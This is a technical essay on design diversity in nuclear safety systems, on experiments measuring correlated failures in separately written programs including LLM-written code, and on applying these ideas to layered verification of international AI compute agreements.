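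Sometimes the remedy lies outside the computers. The Nuclear Energy Institute pointed out that an earlier revision had accepted that a common-cause failure could disable the automatic response to a large pipe break, because leak detectors and operating procedures would let operators act while a leak was still small. The institute wanted the NRC to accept this argument for plants in general. The NRC staff refused because the strength of the argument depends on the plant and on whether its operators can respond in time, but they agreed to consider it case by case.

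For less important equipment, the NRC accepts a lighter, qualitative assessment. The applicant uses the system's design features, the quality of its development and its operating record to show that a common-cause failure is much less likely than the other failures in the plant's safety analysis. This would not be enough for a reactor trip system, but it might be for the chiller that cools the control room, since operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the reactor down if those fail.

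### The 2023 policy

These options result from a policy change that began in August 2022, when the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk arguments, including arguments for having no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved the request with edits on 25 May 2023, in SRM-SECY-22-0076. The new policy keeps the four-point structure of the 1993 policy but loosens each point.

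| Point | 1993 policy | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment | Assess the system's diversity and defence in depth | Do the same, with effort in proportion to the system's importance to risk |
| 2. Analysis | Analyse each common-cause failure with each event in the accident analysis, using realistic assumptions | Use realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both |
| 3. Remedy | Provide a diverse means if the failure could disable a safety function | Show that the failure is reasonably prevented, is mitigated or is not significant to risk |
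| 4. Control room | Provide independent and diverse displays and manual controls | Do the same, or propose another approach if the plant is equally safe |

The third point matters most for a diversity score, because the applicant must now provide a diverse means only if the failure is significant to risk and no other measure has proved adequate. The NRC could therefore accept both a plant with a very diverse backup and a plant with little diversity but a good argument about risk, even though their scores would differ sharply.

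### Arguments from risk

A risk-informed argument uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the plant that combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. The industry had pressed for this approach long before 2023. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, argued for it in its *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004).

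EPRI complained that the traditional method treats software common-cause failure as certain and requires the plant to cope with it. In its view, this sometimes led utilities and the NRC to spend heavily on events and backup systems that had little effect on risk, while neglecting others that mattered more. The method also gave no credit for the ways digital equipment improves safety, such as detecting its own faults. Uncertainty over licensing had led several operators to postpone upgrades, so a rule meant to guard against faulty new equipment can keep ageing equipment in service.

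The risk argument's weakness is that it needs a probability. Suppose a plant needs an automatic trip once a year, and the core is damaged whenever the trip fails. If hidden software defects defeat one trip in 10,000, the core is damaged once in 10,000 years on average, which would worry a regulator. If they defeat one in a million, the average is once in a million years, which might not worry the regulator. A protection system is called on too rarely for its operating record to show which rate is right.

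EPRI acknowledged in 2004 that experts had no agreed way to estimate such probabilities precisely, but argued that qualitative estimates were good enough to show which failures matter. That argument is plausible when the conclusion holds across a wide range of estimates, but much less convincing when a tenfold error would change it. The NRC still holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, although its policy now allows arguments that depend on that likelihood.

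### Scoring controls instead of differences

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft that predates the new policy, proposes a way around part of this problem. The analyst assumes that the digital system fails completely, rather than estimating how likely it is to fail, and calculates how much more often the plant would then suffer core damage, or a large release of radioactive material before emergency measures could take effect. The size of the increase determines how strong the protective measures must be.

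| Required rigour | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added frequency of large early release, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Above 10⁻³ | Above 10⁻⁴ |
| A (strictest) | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| B | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| D | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |

If the two columns give different results, the stricter one applies. A system whose failure would add 3 × 10⁻⁵ to the core damage frequency falls under B, but if it would also add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the frequency of large early releases, it must meet A.

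The analyst then looks for ways the system could go wrong, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analysis runs in this order:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as injury or the release of radioactive material.
2. List the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to those losses.
3. Draw the control structure, showing which controllers command which equipment and what information they receive in return.
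4. Find the unsafe control actions. A command may be unsafe because it is missing, unneeded, early, late or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
5. Work out the scenarios that could produce each unsafe action.
6. Choose control methods that prevent or detect each scenario, or help the plant recover from it, and score their effectiveness against the benchmark for the required rigour.

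For example, failing to command a trip when the reactor's power is too high is an unsafe control action. In one possible scenario, every division uses the same wrong calibration figure. The designer could respond with an independent check of that figure or with a second trip based on pressure. The second trip would add diversity, which the method allows but does not require.

The hazard analysis improves on the 2010 worksheet by tying each measure to a specific way of failing. The worksheet gives the same credit for a different processor whether or not the processor is a likely source of shared failure. The hazard analysis can also reveal faults in the interaction between components that all work as designed. Designers can start it early, when changes are easier to make, and repeat it as the design develops.

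The Nuclear Energy Institute supports its case with a long list of organisations that report using the analysis, including Boeing, Google and NASA. It also notes that the reactor company NuScale applied the method to four safety systems and that the NRC's staff accepted the result. These precedents show that the method is practical and can satisfy a regulator as a way of finding hazards, but not that it can replace diversity. The staff concluded only that NuScale's analysis had identified the hazards of concern and the controls for them.

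The analysis also protects only against scenarios that the analysts find. The NRC therefore asks an applicant who relies on hazard analysis to show that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete". That is hard to prove for a complex system, because an overlooked hazard does not appear in the analysis. A diverse backup may still work when a failure has a cause that nobody foresaw.

The proposal also replaces one score with another. Its benchmarks set how effective the controls must be, but a designer still needs evidence that controls with higher scores prevent more failures. The NRC found no such evidence for the diversity score. For diversity, at least, researchers have tried to collect this evidence by having separate teams write programs for the same task and counting how often the programs fail together.

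## Experiments and models on whether differently made systems fail together

A benchmark for the diversity score needs a measure of joint failure that allows for how often each system fails alone. Bishop, in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, uses a dependency factor:

D = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

Statistically independent systems have a D of 1. A D of 10 means joint failures are ten times as frequent as they would be if the systems were independent, and a D below 1 means each system is more likely to work when the other fails. If the reactor score works, D should fall as the score rises.

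Nobody has tested whether differently made reactor protection systems fail together, but researchers have measured joint failure in programs that differ in some of the listed ways, such as authors, algorithms and programming language. Most of the evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which separately written programs for one task run side by side and the system uses the majority answer.

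### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment testing whether separately written programs for the same task fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

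The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and they emailed their questions about the specification. Knight and Leveson had already rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the 241 outputs for each case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%.

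If the programs failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail on about 126 cases, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. Two or more failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Programmers who worked far apart still wrote programs that failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together about twice. They failed together 325 times, so D is about 150 for this pair.

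About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on a weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis rather than on the specification.

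### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance in their own flight-control experiment, which used programs in six languages.

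In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about four years after the original paper, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is not enough to show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published a statistical test of independence. NASA had led a separate experiment with 20 programs, using a development method close to UCLA's, and its analysts, including John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence.

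The reply also argues that UCLA's process left less room for diversity. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, whereas the six-page launch specification stated only what the program had to do. When programs vote, comparing their intermediate results catches errors early, but it also limits diversity by forcing every team to compute the same intermediate quantities in much the same order.

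NASA's result makes it hard to blame the rejection of independence on careless students, but it does not show that a tenfold excess is typical. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They also did not conclude that voting was useless. On average, a single version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have failed on about one.

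Bishop gives a technical reason why the launch program may exaggerate the dependence. Suppose an output is true whenever any one of several conditions is true. An error in one condition then shows only when all the others are false. Call the proportion of such cases P₀, and let the errors inside two programs occur independently at rates *a* and *b*. The programs visibly fail at rates *a*P₀ and *b*P₀, but they fail together at rate *ab*P₀, so

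D = *ab*P₀ / (*a*P₀ × *b*P₀) = 1/P₀

If P₀ is 0.1, joint failures are ten times as frequent as independence predicts, even though the programmers made unrelated mistakes. The launch program contains many such steps. Bishop reports that these steps could produce dependency factors of one or two orders of magnitude, and thinks the program may be close to a worst case.

Other experiments suggest that the specification is a source of shared faults. In a German experiment on reactor trip software, 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing removed most of the coding errors but left misunderstandings that several teams could share. Preckshot's 21 criteria do not include separately written requirements, although two systems that do different jobs or measure different quantities will usually need them.

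### A much larger collection of programs

Twenty-seven programs for one task are too few to show how dependence varies. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed 36,123 programs for one problem and then 89,402 programs for sixty problems. The programs were submitted to the Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and checks the answers automatically.

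*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a doctoral thesis from the same project, explains the method. The study uses only the first suitable submission from each author and discards programs that fail on every test case. The remaining programs run on a common set of cases, usually 2,500 or 10,000 for each problem. The thesis then examines pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail, which is how a reactor with a backup trip system is meant to work.

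Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but the failures of reliable programs were more strongly correlated. For reliable programs, adding a second program reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 100 on average. This is a large gain, but well below what independent failures would give. For example, if each program failed on one case in 10,000 and the failures were independent, adding a second program would reduce the failure rate by a factor of 10,000.

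Writing the two programs in different languages gave little extra benefit, at least among C, C++ and Pascal. Some faults did depend on the language. For example, Pascal programmers almost never got the limits of a counting loop wrong, while C and C++ programmers got them wrong in many ways. But most faults did not. This supports Preckshot's decision to rank language last among the software criteria.

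The collection also has weaknesses. The programs are short, little is known about the people who wrote them, and van der Meulen found that some had copied code, which can make failures look more correlated than they would be among programmers who worked independently. But the programmers came from all over the world, so a shared teacher or university cannot explain the results.

### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

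In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation of why differently made systems fail together, and van der Meulen restates their model. Some cases are harder than others, and those that are hard for one team are usually hard for other teams.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on case *x*. This is the difficulty of the case. Averaged over the cases that arise in use, the probability that one program fails is

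P(A fails) = E[θ]

Now let two teams work separately, using the same kind of development process. On any particular case *x*, whether one fails has no influence on whether the other does, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the cases gives E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected under independence, and the second is the variance in difficulty across cases. Variance is never negative, so in this model two teams using the same process do no better on average than if they failed independently, and they do equally well only if every case is equally hard.

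For example, suppose two teams each build a program to spot undeclared AI training runs. For 90% of runs, each program has a 0.01 chance of missing the run. The other 10% are hard to spot, perhaps because the developer has spread the work over many small sites, and each program has a 0.5 chance of missing any one of them.

- One program misses: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059
- Both miss, if they were independent: 0.059² = 0.0035
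- Both miss, according to the model: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251

Joint misses are seven times as common as they would be if the misses were independent, even though the teams never communicated or copied each other's mistakes. Almost all of the joint misses come from the hard runs.

The model may also explain why the failures of more reliable programs are more correlated. Suppose both teams remove every error on the easy runs. Each program's miss rate falls from 0.059 to 0.05, but the joint rate hardly changes because almost all joint failures occur on the hard runs. The dependency factor therefore rises from about 7 to 10. A team that tests mainly on ordinary cases can make its own program more reliable while barely reducing how often both programs fail together.

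### When the second system finds different cases hard

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different processes. Each process now has its own difficulty, θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*), and the joint probability becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both processes, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, a pair of systems can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

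Suppose the second team detects training runs from power use, and that a different 10% of runs are hard for its program. Then 10% of runs are hard only for the first program, 10% are hard only for the second, and 80% are easy for both:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.0011

This is less than a third of the rate under independence. The result depends on how far the two sets of hard runs overlap:

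| Share of the first program's hard runs that are also hard for the second | Both miss | Dependency factor D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0011 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.0035 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.0131 | 3.8 |
| All | 0.0251 | 7.2 |

Each program misses 5.9% of runs in every row, so nobody could tell the rows apart by testing the programs separately. The 10% row matches independence because a randomly chosen tenth of all runs would include a tenth of the hard ones.

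Negative dependence occurs in real programs. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor trip software. Researchers later switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs and measured the dependency factor for every pair of faults. The factors ranged from far above 1 to far below it. Some pairs never caused a joint failure because one fault only turned correct 0s into 1s and the other only turned correct 1s into 0s.

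The important quantity for a pair of systems is therefore the covariance of their difficulties, which reflects how far they find the same cases hard. The reactor score does not measure this, because the worksheet has no entry for which cases each system finds hard. Two monitors may find the same runs hard even if they have different makers, chips and languages, and two from the same maker may find different runs hard.

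The differences between two systems listed on a worksheet can still be evidence about how their failures covary. Measuring a different quantity is likely to change which cases are hard, because a signal that is weak in one instrument may be strong in another, whereas using a different programming language seems to change little. A well-calibrated worksheet would give points in proportion to these effects, which someone would first have to measure by running many pairs of systems on the same cases.

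### Does adding differences add protection?

Anyone who adds up points on a worksheet also assumes that each further difference helps. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, tested this assumption on a large population of programs. They compared pairs of programs that had to differ in one or more particular ways with pairs whose differences were left to chance.

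Some combinations did much better than chance differences, but the gains varied greatly between combinations and between programming problems. The researchers concluded that simple universal rules such as "the more diversity the better" do not apply. So a total of 300 points could reflect a combination that works well or badly for the task.

Engineers have continued to build additive scores anyway. In *Optimal Selection of Diversity Types for Safety-Critical Computer Systems*, Kharchenko, Nikitina and Vilkomir (2014) give each type of difference a weight, multiply it by an expert's rating of how much two designs differ in that respect, and sum the results. In their example, programming language has a weight of 0.2, the second highest of seven, while the chip manufacturer has 0.15. That weighting is hard to reconcile with the results from the Online Judge.

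The same example shows that an error in such a score can go unnoticed. The paper prints totals of 0.49 for one pair of designs and 0.73 for another, but its own weights and ratings give 0.42 and 0.38, which reverses their order. A wrong failure rate estimate can eventually be detected by comparing it with the failures that occur, but a diversity total provides no prediction to check in this way. Kharchenko and colleagues also cite estimates that a two-version system retains anywhere from 5% to 90% of the faults of a single version, a range too wide to guide the choice of weights.

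### A checklist that estimates joint failure

A checklist in an annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a more useful output. It converts points into a beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that also affect its redundant partner. The checklist covers diversity, but also the physical separation of the units, operating experience with the design, staff training, maintenance procedures and protection from heat and damp.

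Each measure earns points in two columns, X and Y. The X points are for protection that becomes more effective when automatic diagnostic tests run often, because these can catch the first unit's failure before the second one fails. For failures that the tests do not detect, the score is simply S = X + Y, and a table converts it:

| Score | Beta factor for logic units | Beta factor for sensors and actuators |
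|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a pair of logic units scores 30 points in column X and 25 in column Y, for a total of 55 and a beta factor of 2%. If each unit has a 0.001 probability of being in an undetected failed state, the probability that a shared cause has disabled both is about 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. That is 20 times the one in a million expected if the units failed independently. Measures worth 20 more points, such as separate cable routes and better training, would raise the total to 75 and halve the estimate.

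A beta factor of 2%, unlike a normalised score of 1.0, can be tested against failure data. If a company operates many such pairs and finds that 10% of unit failures affect both units, it has evidence against the checklist. An engineer can also use the beta factor directly in a risk calculation.

The evidence behind the points is much weaker than the form of the answer suggests. The annex bases them on engineering judgement, as with many other diversity weights. It also covers only hardware failures, not design errors in software. The checklist cannot produce a beta factor above 10%, but in the example of the two monitors that find the same runs hard, the joint miss rate of 0.0251 corresponds to a beta factor of about 40%. Applying the checklist to two detection programs could therefore make them look far safer together than they are.

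### When language models write both programs

The highest rank under the human diversity attribute goes to systems designed by different companies. The 2010 report covers this attribute as life-cycle diversity. Applicants have relied heavily on human diversity. According to the foreword of NUREG/CR-7007, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, companies upgrading their plants typically concluded that it was the only attribute they could apply with little regulatory uncertainty.

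Knight and Leveson's results cast doubt on that choice, since programmers 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes. The attribute also assumes that different people do the thinking at different companies. If both companies use language models to write their code, the errors may depend more on the models than on the companies.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used the original specification, 23 models, five coding agents (the software through which a model writes and runs code) and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on a million random cases.

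Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected under independence. One program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for much of the difference between this ratio and the tenfold excess of 1986, because its chance overlaps with the other programs make up roughly three-quarters of the expected count. Among programs in the same language, joint failures ranged from 17 times the expected number in Python to 155 times in Pascal.

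Changing the agent helped only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs. Many of the programs made the same mistake. The task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. These programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger when the points form a long, thin triangle.

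Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. But the worst trio failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct an error that two of the three programs share. No program by OpenAI's agent Codex failed after passing the acceptance tests, so on this task, using Codex alone would have worked better than mixing several agents.

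A single specification might contain an unusually tempting mistake. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, therefore tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They measured how much of the improvement promised by independence a majority vote of three programs delivered:

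| Source of the three programs | Share of the promised improvement |
|---|---|
| One model | 27% |
| At least two models | 44% |
| One programming language | 37% |
| At least two programming languages | 44% |
| One style of prompt | 41% |
| At least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Using different models made the most difference, but it still achieved less than half of the expected improvement. Going from three programs to five raised the overall share achieved only from 43% to 44%. Choosing models carefully helps, since the best pair for diversity reached 59% with three programs. The programs failed together even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which are often the cases where a designer wants a backup.

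Programs that failed in different ways also often had the same flaw. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. Comparing only the patterns of failure would have greatly overstated the programs' diversity.

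Neither study used the strongest models available in December 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but not necessarily more independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a task screening job applicants. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

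The effect of the company itself was small. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on that set of questions, and about 7 points more often on a larger set, where the analysis also controlled for architecture and size. Part of the agreement must come from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, but the study did not compare the models with people. Two systems that give the same wrong answer still fail together, whether they learned it from the same data or were both misled by the question.

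Shared errors also weaken review. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted every wrong answer it would have given itself. The overstatement was often greater for models from the marker's own company. A model checking code written by another model could likewise accept mistakes it would have made itself.

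An assessor who wants to credit two companies with human diversity therefore needs to know which models wrote, reviewed and tested each system, as well as who employed the engineers. The evidence supports little credit for using separate companies if both used the same model, and some credit if they used different ones. The assessor could learn more by running both systems on the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together.

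## Six layers for verifying AI agreements, described by the reactor attributes

Most of the layers proposed for an AI agreement exist only as designs, so an assessor has to compare the designs and cannot test the layers together. Baker and colleagues published a six-layer proposal in July 2025 that is detailed enough for this comparison. They based it on published research and 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware, machine learning and AI policy.

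### What the layers have to establish

The proposal covers rules on work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. The party under inspection, a company or a government, declares which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them, using technology that keeps its models and data secret. The verifier, which may be a rival government or an international body, then has to establish that the declared computing complies with the rules and that no undeclared computing exists. Baker and colleagues divide this into four goals:

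1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work obeys the rules. A company might honestly declare a training run whose data include forbidden biological sequences.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips.

A cheater needs to defeat the checks on only one goal, and will choose the goal where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the overall chance of detecting a violation as roughly the chance for that goal, so six strong checks on declared work do not make up for weak checks on hidden sites.

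They define a layer as a set of similar checks with one for each goal.

### The six layers

One layer sits inside the AI chips. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which can sign certificates recording the code and data that produced a model. A chip could also block unapproved work. Companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei design the chips and the inspected party operates them, so the verifier has to trust hardware that a rival controls.

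Limited versions of these features already exist. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing. This lets two parties run a joint calculation without showing each other their data. But the technology has a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies. Some flaws can't be fixed once a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

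Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Trusted computers then compare the sample with the declared work. Both sides would have to vet the taps' design and manufacture, because a tap could be built to spy on the inspected party or deceive the verifier. The strongest taps would record the traffic of every chip, which would require redesigning proprietary connections that carry terabytes a second. Taps between servers are easier to build but reveal less. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

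Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw and temperature. These measurements don't translate directly into an amount of computing, because a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the work. The verifier therefore reruns random segments of the declared work on trusted chips, confirms the results, and checks whether the confirmed work accounts for nearly all the computing. If the sensors show 10 million chip-hours of activity and the confirmed work needed only 7 million, the operator has to explain the other 3 million.

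The sensors could be simple, but the analysis probably needs a trusted cluster of computers. The verifier would supply and run the cluster, while the inspected party would control what information left it.

The other three layers depend mainly on people. In a whistleblower programme, staff would regularly visit a building that the verifier secures, perhaps each staying for the same length of time so that nobody could pick out an informant. In interviews, the verifier would question staff and look for inconsistent answers. National intelligence agencies would run the last layer, using human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, and would not need the inspected state's cooperation.

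All three have precedents and need little new technology, but their reliability is unclear. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A violation on that scale would involve many people who could reveal it, though a secret project might involve far fewer.

The layers meet the four goals in these ways:

| Layer | 1. Declared work is real | 2. It obeys the rules | 3. No other work in known data centres | 4. No hidden data centres |
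|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security | Signed certificates | Tests run on the AI chips | A complete set of certificates | Chips that refuse unapproved work |
| Network taps | Traffic compared with the declaration | Tests run on trusted chips | Traffic that no declaration explains | Servers that refuse unapproved work, or tracking of chips from factory to disposal |
| Analogue sensors | Rerunning samples | Tests run on trusted chips | Accounting for all computing | Either of the same two methods |
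| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Reports from staff | Reports from staff | Reports from staff and suppliers |
| Interviews | Staff answers | Staff answers | Staff answers | Staff answers |
| Intelligence | Sources, intercepts, hacking | The same | The same | The same |

### What "largely independent" means

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" because of how they put them together. They listed checks that might plausibly withstand a determined government, then sorted them into sets that overlapped as little as possible, each with its own assumptions and drawbacks. A reactor engineer would call this diversity, but not independence, because some layers share equipment. The sorting also gives little evidence of statistical independence, and Baker and colleagues do not express "largely independent" as a probability or estimate how often two layers would fail together.

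The argument rests on the assumptions behind each kind of layer. The chip layer relies on the security features in the AI chips working. Taps and sensors are meant to work even if those features fail. The people-based layers rely on a large group struggling to keep a secret, which has nothing to do with chips.

They also argue that the layers protect one another. Tampering with chips requires engineers, who might talk, so a whistleblower programme makes the chip layer harder to defeat. But this also makes the chip layer partly dependent on the whistleblower layer. If the engineers stay silent, the whistleblower layer fails and the chip layer loses that protection.

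The proposal openly acknowledges other dependencies:

- Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data.
- Sensors do not show whether a declaration is true, so their layer relies on rerunning samples of the work.
- Taps cannot read encrypted traffic unless the inspected party shares the keys. Confidential computing, part of the chip layer, may encrypt that traffic.
- Chips that refuse unapproved work help against hidden data centres only after someone has located the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with satellite images and human informants.
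- All the technical checks need secure hardware and software at every level, from the circuits to the verifier's own programs.
- Better security for AI systems could make it harder for intelligence agencies to hack them.
- If violators could train a model on thousands of consumer devices, all three technical layers would be undermined, because they watch specialised AI chips.
- Automation reduces the number of staff who could report a violation.

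None of these makes the layers useless together. They do mean that counting to six overstates the protection against some failures.

### How the Oxford report argues for redundancy

Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, distinguish two ways to combine checks. In compound verification, one check covers a weakness in another. For example, monitoring a chip from the factory to the data centre makes it harder to tamper with the chip's security features. In parallel verification, a cheat has to defeat separate checks. If the chance of evading one is 20% and the chance of evading the other is 5%, the chance of evading both is

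0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

They state that this holds only if the checks are fully independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from 0 to 5%.

Harack and colleagues' main candidates for parallel checks are confidential computing on the AI chips and new networking hardware that records traffic. Each produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that can later show whether revealed data matches the original. They call the pair "two independent mechanisms" because each has a different root of trust, the protected hardware its guarantees depend on. But both send their evidence to a neutral data centre for checking, and both depend on the same kinds of inspection, monitoring and advanced security.

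Suppose there is a 3% chance that a cheat can corrupt the neutral data centre, and that this is already part of the 20% and 5% figures. When the data centre is sound, the chances of evading the two checks are

(0.20 − 0.03) / 0.97 ≈ 0.175 and (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.97 ≈ 0.021

If the checks are otherwise independent, the chance of evading both is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.175 × 0.021 ≈ 0.034

This is more than three times the figure for independent checks, and nearly all of it comes from the shared data centre. The Oxford report suggests that crucial activities could go to several neutral facilities in different jurisdictions, which would reduce the problem if the facilities did not all have the same weakness.

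Combining checks can also create new weaknesses. To match recorded traffic with the original data, the inspected party would have to reveal the key that encrypted the traffic. If that were a chip's permanent private key, revealing it would undermine the chip's security. Harack and colleagues suggest using a separate key for each job.

They have less confidence in staff testimony than Baker and colleagues do. A state can choose loyal staff for a secret project, hide the project from everyone else, or threaten potential whistleblowers and their families. For their analysis, they assume that whistleblower programmes can help in open settings such as academic research but not in military or secret government projects. Under that assumption, only five or even four of the six layers remain in the cases that would worry a rival most.

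### Translating the seven attributes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2010 report, NUREG/CR-7007, uses seven attributes instead of Preckshot's six. It splits equipment into the manufacturer and the logic processing equipment, and renames human diversity "life-cycle" and software diversity "logic". All seven have rough equivalents in AI verification. The table gives examples of differences that deserve some credit and counterexamples that deserve little or none.

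| Attribute | Meaning for an AI check | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The technology or approach | An analogue power meter and a digital certificate from the chip | Taps on each server and taps on each rack, when the traffic is encrypted |
| Equipment manufacturer | Chip designer, foundry (the factory that makes the chip) and firmware supplier | An AI chip from a leading foundry and a tap made in an older factory that both sides supervise | Two brands of chip from one foundry, with firmware from one supplier |
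| Logic processing equipment | The processor that carries out the check | AI chips run the work, and a different type of processor reruns samples | The trusted cluster reruns the work on the same model of chip, which has the same hidden fault |
| Function | The way the check counters a violation | One system tracks chips, and another makes them refuse unapproved work | One system tracks chips and another meters power in known data centres, when the violation is at a hidden site |
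| Life-cycle | The companies, states and AI tools that wrote and tested the system | Rival states write separate analysis programs with different AI models | Two companies use the same AI model to write and test their programs |
| Signal | The quantity observed: chip state, network traffic, power draw or human testimony | Power draw and an engineer's testimony | Power draw and chip temperature, since almost all the power becomes heat |
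| Logic | The reasoning from evidence to verdict | One program predicts the traffic from the declared code, and another reconstructs the code from the traffic | Two programs account for computing separately but use the same wrong estimate of chip efficiency |

The function row needs the most care. Control rods and injected boron work differently, but both stop the same nuclear reaction. Likewise, two AI checks that use different methods can back each other up only if they counter the same violation. Power metering is very different from chip tracking, but it cannot back up the tracking of chips that have gone elsewhere, because the meters are only in known data centres.

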